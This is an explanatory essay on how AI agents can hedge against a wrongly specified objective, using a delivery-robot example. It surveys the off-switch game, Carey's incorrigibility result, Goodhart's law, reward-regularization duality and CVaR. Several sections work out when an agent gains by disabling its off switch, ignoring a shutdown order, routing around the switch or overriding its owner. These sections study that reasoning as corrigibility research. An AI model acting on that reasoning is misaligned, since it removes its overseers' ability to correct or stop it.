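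This caution came from planning for the worst case. The researchers drew a sample of reward functions from the belief and chose the path with the best value under the worst function in the sample. The belief alone would not have made the robot cautious, since a robot that maximizes the mean can replace its belief with the averaged reward function. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as picking actions whose rewards have low variance across the sampled functions. This variance reflects uncertainty about the objective, not chance events such as bad weather.

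Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. With the usual numbers, a worst-case planner takes the road. But suppose the designer shifts each reward function so that crossing the lawn is worth 0. The road is then worth −7 under reward function 1 and 5 under reward function 2. The shift doesn't change how either function ranks the routes, but the worst value is now −7 for the road and 0 for the lawn, so the robot crosses the lawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the robot's average behaviour in the test environment worked best. They add that the right choice probably depends on the situation.

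Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found it much more reliable to take the worst reward function separately at every step than once for the whole path, because each sampled function then needs to assign low reward to only one kind of terrain. Choosing the worst function at every step makes the plan more conservative, and both methods avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the belief over reward functions well.

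### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can ask a person before acting. Let U be the value of a proposed action to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without asking, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to permit it or switch the robot off.

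A person who never makes mistakes permits the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the values of the other two options, and waiting is never worse than either of them. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] ).

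It is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative.

Suppose the road is closed, so the delivery robot can only cross the lawn, which is worth 4 on average, or switch off. If the robot waits for the owner, half the time the owner lets it cross and it gets 10, and half the time the owner switches it off and it gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average. This is 1 more than crossing without waiting, because the owner prevents the half of crossings that would have given a reward of −2.

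A robot that is certain of the averaged reward function thinks crossing is worth exactly 4, so it expects the owner to give permission. Waiting is then also worth 4, and the robot gains nothing by it. If it thinks the owner makes a mistake one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 3.96, and it does better to disable the switch. It behaves differently from the uncertain robot only because somebody who knows the objective can intervene.

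The robot has to be really uncertain, in the sense that some of its candidate functions make the action bad and others make it good. The person's decision also has to depend on U. If a storm cuts the robot's power half the time regardless of the reward function, staying exposed to the storm is worth 2 and avoiding it is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a belief about U that is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²:

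Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. The left-hand term is what the robot gains because the overruling carries information, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The right-hand term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random.

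Making the robot extremely unsure would make it always wait, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes poor use of what it knows. In the paper's simulations, the value to the customer was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Adding uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

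### People who make mistakes

The derivation assumed an owner who always decides correctly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and allow any belief and any error rates. They treat a person who errs as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences, which lets them use standard game theory. Waiting is then worth

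P(U ≥ 0) · P(permits | U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · P(permits | U < 0) · E[U | U < 0].

For the delivery robot, this comes to 5 − 5e₁ − e₂, where e₁ is the probability that the owner refuses a good crossing and e₂ is the probability that the owner permits a bad one. If the two are equal, the robot waits if the owner is wrong less than one time in six. But an owner who permits everything leaves the robot with 4, the same as if it hadn't asked, while one who never permits a bad crossing but refuses more than a fifth of the good ones gives it a reason to disable the switch. This robot's incentive to avoid human oversight therefore comes mostly from the owner being too cautious.

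With the Boltzmann model, serious errors are rarer than trivial ones. Waiting is worth 4.88 if the owner has β = 1 and almost exactly 4 if β = 5, the value assumed for the daughter. If the owner is noisier than that, the robot crosses without asking.

A robot should sometimes override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot acts on its own estimate of the error rates. If that estimate is wrong, the robot will override a competent owner because the estimate appears to justify it.

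A rational person can also make a bad decision because the robot has seen something that the person hasn't. Suppose the weather matters twice as much as usual, so crossing is worth 14 on dry ground or 6 on wet under reward function 1, and 2 or −6 under reward function 2. The robot has a moisture sensor but can't report the reading, and the owner knows the reward function but not the weather. If the robot always waits, the owner gives permission only under reward function 1, and the average is 5. If the robot crosses whenever the ground is dry and waits only when it is wet, the average is 5.5. The best joint plan therefore has the robot cross without waiting for permission half the time, even though both parties are rational and want the same thing.

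Under that plan, the owner can infer from the robot's decision to wait that the ground is wet. Because of this sort of signalling, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. Garber and colleagues found this surprising result in their 2025 work on partially observable off-switch games, and Nayebi (2025) reports it in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Designers therefore can't assume that a robot will defer more to a better-informed supervisor.

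### When the right objective isn't among the candidates

Reward uncertainty protects against an error only if the belief allows for that error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a programming mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximize a reward function that only the human knows.)

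In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows its value. In 10% of games, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This faulty machine always rates the risky action higher, whatever probability it assigns to θ being 1. In the 5% of games where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever strategy the human uses. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates a higher expected value for ignoring it.

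The delivery robot has the same problem if a sign error turns the penalty of 12 into a bonus of 12. It is still unsure which reward function is right, but crossing is now worth 10 under one and 22 under the other. Neither gives the owner a reason to refuse, so the robot must treat a refusal as a mistake. If it assumes the owner errs 1% of the time, waiting is worth 15.84 and crossing is worth 16, so it crosses without waiting.

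Carey's result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot's belief is correct. One possible response is to include more candidate reward functions. If the faulty robot also gave a probability of 10% to the true reward function 2, under which crossing is worth −2, and split the rest evenly between 10 and 22, it would wait for the same fallible owner, but would gain only about 0.05 by waiting. Carey answers that nobody can compute with a belief that covers everything that might matter. Practical systems will use approximations, which can contain their own errors.

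Another response is to let the machine check its own model. In a proposal by Milli and colleagues that Carey discusses, the machine obeys for a trial period, then obeys permanently if its model fails to predict the orders it receives. Carey describes a machine whose model merges two actions into one. It predicts every order, passes the check, and then keeps carrying out the worse of the two actions.

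Carey concludes that obedience to the switch shouldn't depend on the machine's belief. If the machine in his game has hard-coded obedience, the human can order the safe action, shut down any machine that takes the risky one, and get 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down. Giving it exactly the reward it expects from continuing makes it indifferent once it reaches the switch, but it will still take a route that avoids the switch if that route offers any small benefit. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with a slight incentive to keep it, but he leaves open how to provide that incentive.

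### When nothing is left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to get information from the human, so it stops deferring when it no longer needs that information. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Let p be the probability the delivery robot assigns to reward function 2. As long as crossing looks good on average, the decision of an owner who never errs is worth 2p to the robot, which is 1 when p is 1/2 and 0.1 when p is 5%. If the owner errs 1% of the time, the robot stops waiting for the owner's decision once p falls below about 4.8%. The robot's design hasn't changed, and the owner may want to keep control just as much as before.

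The robot can also learn about the objective from sources other than the owner's decision. Suppose the owner's messages reveal whether lawn damage matters. A robot that disables its switch, reads the messages and then crosses only under reward function 1 gets 5 on average, while a robot that waits for an owner who errs 5% of the time gets 4.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their model.

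If the robot's candidate reward functions include the true one and the messages are reliable, the owner's gain is the right standard to judge it by, and the robot can be defended because it learns what the owner wants and does it, leaving the owner better off by 0.3. But the switch is there for cases in which these assumptions fail. If the owner is growing rare orchids in the lawn and no candidate function accounts for them, the robot may still conclude from the messages that reward function 1 is right. It will then treat the owner's refusal as an error, just as Carey's faulty machine would.

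The robot may also run out of evidence while it is still uncertain. If it can't learn from the messages or the owner whether damage matters, it keeps a probability of 1/2 on each reward function and crosses, because the average reward is 4. It is then maximizing a fixed mixture of reward functions as hard as it can.

### Does a mixture escape Goodhart's law?

Researchers disagree about whether it is safe to optimize an average of possible reward functions. Stuart Armstrong has argued that Goodhart's law loses its force if an agent properly represents its uncertainty about the objective. Abram Demski replies in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that an average of several roughly correct utility functions (for this purpose, reward functions) is just another roughly correct function, so if optimizing one of them is dangerous, optimizing the average should be too. The average may withstand more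 optimization, but he sees no reason to think it won't eventually fail.

Averaging favors plans that do well under many candidates, but a minority can still lose everything. Suppose the robot has ten equally likely reward functions, and draining a pond to make a shortcut gains 100 under nine of them and loses 500 under the tenth. The average is +40, so the robot drains the pond. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the robot trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the outcome. Demski points out that, in the worst case, a function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration. He accepts that plausible candidates will usually overlap, which makes the worst case less likely.

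Armstrong's side answers that the result depends on the shape of the candidate reward functions. If the tenth function treats the pond as essential and assigns −10,000 to its loss, the average is −910 and the robot leaves the pond alone. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* builds a mixture on this principle. It distinguishes variables that are good in proportion to their amount, variables that are necessary for anything else to have value, and variables that are disastrous if they go negative. An agent that isn't sure which variables are necessary then loses a fixed fraction of its expected utility whenever it gives one up, which a moderate gain elsewhere can't offset. Errors in the exact weights do little harm.

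The same essay argues against the worst-case rule that the Lavaland robots used. If there are a trillion candidate variables and only one matters, a worst-case planner still protects each of them as if it were certain to matter. If one of them is already doing badly, the planner will give up almost any amount elsewhere for a tiny chance of improving it. Anyone with a good argument for caution in some situation can add it to the mixture as a probability and a loss. A commenter argues that worst-case planning makes sense against an adversary, such as an enemy laying landmines. Demski thinks such situations call for randomization, as with the thief on the road. He finds quantilizers appealing because they allow stronger optimization as the designer becomes surer of the utility function.

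The essay also concedes that a mixture fails if it omits or miscategorizes a variable that people care about. Demski's other main objection is similar. Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the candidates is true, but the world is more complicated than any list of candidates that a machine inside it can hold.

*AISC team report* (2023), by a group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, takes a position between the two. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with variance 1, and a proxy score adds a random error with variance 1. An action that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only 2. Another action scores 3, but its error variance is only 0.25, so its expected true value is 2.4. An agent that maximizes the proxy picks the first action and, on average, gets less value than the score indicated. An agent that knows the error variances picks the second, and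 its estimate is right on average, so in this sense Bayesian reasoning does overcome Goodhart's law.

But if the agent wrongly thinks that both variances are 0.25, it expects 3.2 from the first action, picks it, and gets 2 on average. The report calls this a second-level Goodhart's law, since the agent's estimated belief is now a proxy for the belief it should have had. Adding a belief about how good that belief is would only move the problem up another level. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximizing a proxy utility function is harmful, suggests that such cases are a problem for applying decision theory in general.

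Demski and Armstrong agree that maximizing the average is the best an agent can do if its belief is correct, and that it can go badly wrong if an important variable is missing. They disagree about how close to complete a real list of candidates can get. Demski's view is more convincing for a powerful agent, because a stronger search is more likely to find the plans on which all the candidates are wrong. Armstrong's mixture is still a clear improvement on a single reward function when designers know what matters but not how much weight each thing deserves.

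### Deference without doubt

Nayebi avoids these problems by rewarding deference directly instead of deriving it from the agent's belief about the reward function. His agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, which reward it, from most to least weight, for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing its task. The deference term is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts on its own or switches itself off.

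The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh the terms above it. If task rewards lie between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy the conditions. Waiting then gains 86 from the deference term, while the choice of action can change the task term by at most 20. The delivery robot would wait for the owner even if it was certain that crossing was worth 10 and thought the owner was usually wrong. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits, whatever each side can observe. If training produces only approximations of the five terms, the probability of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the total error. He extends a similar bound to longer tasks and to agents that create copies of themselves.

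This removes the incentive to stop deferring once the robot has learned enough. But the robot waits because its designer rewards it for waiting, so the proof guarantees real deference only to the extent that the deference term captures it. In the off-switch game, waiting is one of three labelled moves, but for a language model connected to a company's computers, a learned term has to recognize every way of getting around a supervisor, including ways nobody thought of in training. Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is the coverage of the training data and how well the learned terms generalize. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate these safety conditions after an attacker has modified it.

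Waiting doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi shows that an agent can be perfectly responsive to human control and still do harm on average, if the human permits harmful actions. His guarantee that people benefit assumes that shutdown is safe and that a vigilant supervisor switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests this would be better.

### Deference and the weather

A robot that is cautious about its returns may still pursue the wrong objective, as the one that was certain of reward function 1 did. A deferential robot may instead pursue the right objective without being cautious about its returns. Suppose that under reward function 1, crossing the lawn returns 110 on dry ground and −90 on wet, instead of 12 and 8. Under reward function 2, it returns 98 on dry ground and −102 on wet. The averages are still 10 and −2, so crossing without asking is still worth 4 and waiting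 for the owner is still worth 5.

A robot that maximizes its mean return therefore behaves as before. It asks permission, and an owner who also goes by the mean grants it when reward function 1 is the right one. Half of the permitted crossings then end with a return of −90. The variance of the return under each reward function has risen from 4 to 10,000, but the robot defers because it is uncertain about U, and the variance of that uncertainty is 36 in both cases.

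An owner who dislikes such gambles can refuse, and the robot will comply. But this caution comes from the owner, and it helps only if the robot asks and the owner knows about the −90. Once the robot is certain that reward function 1 is right, it gains nothing by asking, and it crosses the lawn even if the road is open again. A robot that judged each option by the average of the worst half of its outcomes would score the lawn at −90 and take the road.

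## Exact results that link the three

Random action, caution about returns and doubt about the objective protect the delivery robot against different errors. Several theorems nevertheless show that one kind of protection can be equivalent to another. An agent that acts at random can be hedging against wrong rewards, and an agent that maximizes CVaR is hedging against wrong transition probabilities. However, each theorem covers only certain errors, and the robot's missing penalty for lawn damage is rarely among them.

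### A policy penalty as a hedge against altered rewards

The one-step case shows how Brekelmans and colleagues prove that a KL penalty on the policy amounts to a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy and then alters the rewards. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

The tool is convex duality. A convex function is the maximum of the linear functions that never exceed it, and the KL penalty is convex in the policy. It can therefore be written as

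β KL(π‖π_ref) = max over Δ { Σ π(a)Δ(a) − β[Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) − 1] }.

To check this, set the derivative with respect to Δ(a) to zero. The solution is Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and substituting it back gives the penalty on the left. Subtracting both sides from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

Σ π(a)r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = min over Δ { Σ π(a)[r(a) − Δ(a)] + β[Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) − 1] }.

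Now read Δ(a) as the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a. The first term is what the policy earns after the alteration, and the second is a price that the adversary pays. In the worst case the price is zero, because exp(Δ(a)/β) equals π(a)/π_ref(a) and the sum comes to 1. We can therefore replace the price with a limit:

Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The altered reward functions within this limit form the robust set. The policy earns at least the value of the penalized objective under every one of them.

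Under the averaged reward function, the lawn is worth 4 and the road 3. With a fair coin as the reference and β = 1, the soft-optimal robot crosses the lawn with probability 0.73. The adversary's worst alteration lowers the lawn's value by log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and raises the road's by log(0.5/0.27) = 0.62. Both are then worth 3.62, which is also the value of the penalized objective. Every policy earns 3.62 against this adversary, so the robot can't do better by changing its policy. Game theorists call this an indifference condition, and it holds at the equilibrium of many games.

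The table compares four policies. The guarantee is the least each policy can earn under any reward function in the robust set. The last two columns give each policy's expected reward under the robot's two candidate reward functions.

| Probability of crossing | Guarantee | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.73 | 3.62 | 8.12 | −0.66 |
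| 1 | 3.31 | 10 | −2 |

The soft-optimal policy has the best guarantee, 3.62, but it earns −0.66 under reward function 2, so that reward function must lie outside the robust set. Reward function 2 lowers the reward for the lawn by 6 and leaves the reward for the road unchanged, which makes the sum in the adversary's constraint about 202, when the maximum allowed is 1. With these settings, the adversary can never lower either action's reward by more than log 2, or about 0.69.

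A stronger penalty enlarges the robust set but doesn't bring reward function 2 into it. Because the exponential is convex, any alteration within the limit leaves the reference policy's average reward the same or higher, so an adversary that lowers the reward for one action has to raise it for another. An alteration that only lowers the reward for the lawn breaks the limit for every β. A penalty forgotten in a written reward function is an error of this kind, and it is also the error in such functions that worries safety researchers most.

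*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to such errors by giving the adversary an extra budget ε, which lowers the guarantee by ε. The budget has to be about 5.31 to include reward function 2, which reduces the guarantee to 3.62 − 5.31 = −1.69. This weaker guarantee holds, but the robot could have had 3 for certain by taking the road.

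The reference policy and β determine which alterations the set allows, and the policy determines which of them is worst. Evidence about the objective doesn't change which alterations are allowed. A robot that knows the penalty for damage is exactly 6 has the same robust set as one that considers penalties of 0 and 12 equally likely, even though only the second has uncertainty about the penalty to hedge against.

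In tasks with several steps, the adversary changes the reward for every action in every state. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent gets 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty hedges against a stronger adversary but also lowers the guaranteed value.

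### Other versions of the duality

Several papers give versions of this result, with different robust sets. The earliest of these, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019), studies maximum entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL), which rewards the agent for the entropy of its policy. In a one-step problem, this gives the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, because the two objectives differ only by a constant.

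The constant affects the guarantee. With entropy in place of the KL penalty, the robot's objective is 4.31 instead of 3.62. No policy can earn more than 4 under the averaged function, so that function can't be in the robust set. Every function in the set raises the reward of both actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) state in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that MaxEnt RL isn't robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this odd conclusion to the missing reference policy. The original function belongs to the set once the limit includes the reference policy.

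Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, generalize the duality to any objective that is concave in the shares of time the agent spends on each state and action. This covers imitation learning as well as entropy. They also prove that the resulting policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward function. For the delivery robot, this doesn't favor the resulting policy over any other, because the worst-case function makes both actions worth 3.62 and every policy is therefore optimal for it.

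Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) also work in the opposite direction in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. The designer first chooses a set of possible reward functions, and the theorem gives the penalty that protects against them. This order is more natural for safety because the set can reflect what the designer knows. If the rewards in a state can be anywhere within a distance ρ of the estimate, the penalty is ρ times the length of the vector of action probabilities, √(Σ π(a)²). With ρ = 2, the robot crosses with probability 0.69.

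But this set also allows the road to be worth less than 3, and the robot knows that it isn't. A set that matches the robot's uncertainty lets the lawn's value vary by 6 in either direction and keeps the road's value fixed. If p is the probability of crossing the lawn, the penalty is 6p. The objective is 4p + 3(1 − p) − 6p = 3 − 5p, so the best policy is deterministic and never crosses the lawn.

Derman and colleagues note that some deterministic policy is optimal if each action's reward varies independently of the others, within a set that doesn't depend on the policy. Robustness to a wrong reward function therefore doesn't by itself require a random policy. Randomness helps when the adversary's changes to the rewards are linked, as in the robust set of Brekelmans and colleagues, where lowering one action's reward means raising another's.

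The duality can reduce computation time, whatever its relevance to safety. Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy on a 5-by-5 grid in 0.02 seconds with the right penalty, whereas solving for the worst case at every step took 54.8 seconds. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from planning to learning from experience, including with neural networks.

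### Random actions and varied routes

An agent with a random policy may still stay close to a single route. State entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states, and Ashlag and colleagues compare rewarding it with rewarding policy entropy. Both protect against an adversary that alters the rewards. With policy entropy, the adversary's worst alteration depends on the action probabilities in each state. With state entropy, it also depends on how often the agent visits each state, so the adversary can target the states the agent relies on.

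They trained agents on an empty grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners, and then changed the grid. When a large wall blocked part of it, agents trained with state entropy reached the goal considerably more often than the others. When small obstacles were scattered evenly, agents trained with policy entropy did slightly better. State-entropy agents also did better when the goal was moved to a random place. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of state entropy, because those agents also got some reward for policy entropy to keep training stable.

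State entropy is also harder to estimate. If training measures it on one run at a time, the best-scoring policy may be a deterministic policy that takes the longest route to the goal, because that route visits the most states. Agents trained with too few runs per estimate lost much of their robustness, but their performance on the original task hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on that task would miss the problem.

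### When the goal is hidden

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine also construct a problem in which the agent doesn't know its goal and the best policy is random. Nature draws a target behaviour from a known belief p. The agent then tries again and again, with the same policy each time, until it happens to produce the target. If the policy produces behaviour τ with probability π(τ), the average number of tries is 1/π(τ), so the expected cost is

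Σ p(τ)/π(τ).

Minimizing this subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 gives p(τ)/π(τ)² the same value for every τ. The best policy is therefore proportional to the square root of the belief:

π(τ) = √p(τ) / Σ √p(τ′).

Suppose a customer is waiting at one of two doors, the front with probability 0.8 and the back with probability 0.2. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the robot should try the front door two thirds of the time. It then needs 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 tries on average. A robot that always tries the front door never finds the customer in a fifth of cases, so its expected number of tries is infinite. Trying the doors in proportion to their probabilities, as people and many animals often do in experiments, takes 2 tries on average, the same as choosing by a fair coin flip.

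A robot that remembers its failures does better than all of these. Without any randomness, it tries the front door first and the back door second, and needs 1.2 tries on average. As with the identical-looking states earlier, random choice here makes up for missing memory. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a doctor who tries treatments until the patient recovers, but a doctor would remember which ones had failed.

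The construction also assumes that each failed attempt is equally bad and that the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. A robot with only one attempt should always go to the front door. If a failed attempt can destroy something, minimizing the number of attempts is the wrong objective.

MaxEnt RL solves the hidden-goal problem if the reward for behaviour τ is ½ log p(τ). The exponential of this reward is √p(τ), so the soft-optimal policy with a uniform reference and β = 1 is the best policy for the problem. The reward must encode the belief p rather than reward the agent for success. In tasks with several steps, the theorem also assumes that some policy can produce the required distribution of behaviours. Random transitions may rule this out, since the robot can't cross a dry lawn more often than the weather allows.

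Eysenbach and Levine tested the result on ten random problems with five options each, and MaxEnt RL converged to the best policy. They supplied the reward ½ log p themselves, with some noise, so the test confirms the algebra but is not evidence that the rewards people write have this form.

They suggest that MaxEnt RL may work well in practice because it always solves some hidden-goal problem, even if nobody knows which. But any soft-optimal policy solves such a problem, whatever the agent believes. For example, the delivery robot's policy of 0.73 and 0.27 is optimal for a forgetful agent that gives the lawn an 88% chance of being the hidden target, whereas the robot gives each reward function a probability of 1/2.

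### Thompson sampling

A belief about the reward function can also lead to random action more directly. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts as if it were true. The delivery robot draws reward function 1 with probability 0.5 and crosses the lawn. Otherwise, it draws reward function 2 and takes the road. The soft-optimal robot, by comparison, crosses with probability 0.73.

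The two rules respond differently to a change in belief, as the table shows. The soft-optimal robot has β = 1 and a fair coin as its reference.

| Probability of reward function 2 | Thompson sampling crosses | Soft-optimal robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |

Thompson sampling stops being random once the robot is certain which reward function is right. If reward function 2 is right and the robot observes its rewards, it crosses the lawn exactly once, on the second trip on average. A soft-optimal robot that is certain of reward function 2 still crosses on about 7 trips in a thousand, indefinitely. If a robot using Thompson sampling never observes its reward for crossing, it stays uncertain and crosses half the time, indefinitely.

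The rule also doesn't account for how much is at stake. If the possible penalty for damage is 1,200 instead of 12, the averaged reward for crossing is −590. The soft-optimal robot then almost never crosses, but the Thompson robot still crosses half the time. It picks the action that is best under the reward function it has drawn, and reward function 1, under which crossing is best, still has a probability of 1/2. Thompson sampling is an exploration method, and it makes sense when mistakes are tolerable and the agent can learn from them.

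Eysenbach and Levine remark in the 2019 paper that one can view MaxEnt RL as Thompson sampling, with the exponentiated return as the belief. The formulas are similar, since the soft-optimal policy multiplies a reference by exp(r/β) and normalizes, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood and normalizes. But the result is a distribution over actions, and calling it a belief about which action is best doesn't make it the robot's belief, which assigns probability 0.5 to the lawn being the better choice.

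Thompson sampling and the soft-optimal policy agree exactly for a particular kind of belief. Suppose the robot's estimates of 4 and 3 have independent errors, and each error is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/β)). This is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With β = 1, the lawn is truly better with probability 0.73, so the robot crosses it with that probability under either rule. Here β measures how unsure the robot is. If evidence halves the errors, the robot crosses with probability 0.88 under Thompson sampling. The soft-optimal policy matches this only if the designer also halves β, which a designer who chose β to keep a model's language fluent has no reason to do.

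### CVaR as a guard against wrong probabilities

The remaining link connects the return distribution to errors in the model of the environment. Ashlag and colleagues make the usual distinction between robust methods, which address epistemic uncertainty about an MDP, and risk-averse methods, which address the aleatoric randomness within it. Chow, Tamar and colleagues showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that for CVaR, the robust and risk-averse problems have the same solution.

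Instead of averaging the worst fraction α of outcomes, one can compute CVaR by letting an adversary change the probabilities, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ { E[ξZ] : 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α, E[ξ] = 1 }.

Here ξ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. The adversary's best choice is to raise the worst outcomes to the limit and set the rest to zero, which leaves exactly the worst fraction α. (A quantilizer does the same at the other end, with the highest-ranked actions.)

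Under the averaged function, crossing the lawn returns 6 on dry ground and 2 on wet. With α = 1/2, the adversary can double the chance of rain from 50% to 100%, which lowers the average return to 2, the CVaR of crossing. With α = 0.8, the adversary can multiply the chance of rain by at most 1.25, to 62.5%. The worst average return is then 3.5, still better than the road's 3. A robot that maximizes this CVaR therefore crosses, and crossing has the higher average return for any chance of rain up to 62.5%.

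Over several steps, Chow and colleagues let the adversary multiply each transition probability by a factor, provided the product of the factors along any possible run is at most 1/α. If the robot crosses twice and α is 1/2, the adversary can make rain certain on the first crossing but must then leave the second unchanged, for an expected total of 2 + 4 = 6. This equals the average of the worst half of two-crossing totals. Taking the worst half afresh at each step would make rain certain on both crossings. That takes a factor of 4, which corresponds to α = 1/4, so the robot would be more cautious than its designer asked for.

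The equivalence gives CVaR a second justification, since a designer who doesn't mind risk may still distrust the estimated probabilities. If the robot's model puts the chance of crashing into the greenhouse at one in a million and the true chance is one in a thousand, covering the error takes an α of about 0.001. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so if the model gives a crash zero probability, no α is small enough to cover the error.

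The adversary also can't change the reward for an outcome. CVaR therefore didn't help the robot that was certain of reward function 1, because changing the weather couldn't add the penalty missing from that function.

### Why one hedge can't replace the other

A policy penalty guards against altered rewards, while CVaR guards against altered transitions. Ashlag and colleagues prove that a penalty that depends only on the policy and the estimated transitions can't reproduce a worst case over transitions. If every state and action has the same reward, the return is the same whatever the transitions are, so the penalty must be zero for every policy. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it would then be zero for all other rewards too. Derman and colleagues solve this by letting the penalty also depend on the values of the states. For transitions within a given distance of the estimate,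 the penalty grows with the size of those values, because a wrong transition can reduce the return more when the values are larger.

The 2021 paper by Eysenbach and Levine connects entropy to robustness against changed transitions, but only through a lower bound and a different reward. The agent must maximize the logarithm of its original reward, plus a bonus for entering states where the outcome of an action is hard to predict. In one experiment, they trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target and then put an obstacle in the way. The MaxEnt policy had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the ordinary policy almost always ran into it. They add that robustness requires a fairly large weight on entropy.

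Entropy can also make an agent's worst outcomes worse, and Ashlag and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in CVaR can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the robot chooses between a certain return of 4 and a gamble that returns 1,006 or −1,000 with equal probability, for an average of 3. An ordinary robot always takes the 4. The soft-optimal robot with β = 1 and a fair coin as its reference gambles on 27% of trips, because its policy depends only on the average returns. It loses 1,000 on about 13% of trips, so the average of its worst tenth is −1,000. Increasing the gamble's win and loss equally makes this figure arbitrarily bad without changing the policy.

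The same KL formula, with opposite signs, produces both caution and random action. The soft-optimal robot's objective of 3.62 is the exponential utility, with λ = 1, of using the fair coin to choose between rewards of 4 and 3. The agent controls the distribution and shifts it towards high rewards, subject to a KL penalty. A lawn crossing has an exponential utility of 2.7 with λ = −1, where an adversary controls the weather and shifts it towards rain, subject to the same kind of penalty.

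Confusing the distribution an agent controls with one the environment controls can therefore reverse the agent's attitude to risk. Some researchers derive MaxEnt RL by treating control as inference, where the agent's actions are inferred given that it succeeded. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) warn that directly maximizing the likelihood of success makes the agent seek risk, although maximizing a suitable lower bound on that likelihood avoids this. In the lawn example, the direct method applies λ = 1 to the weather, as if the robot could choose a dry day, and so values a crossing at 5.3 when its average return is only 4.

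## Outcome spread and random action mistaken for ignorance

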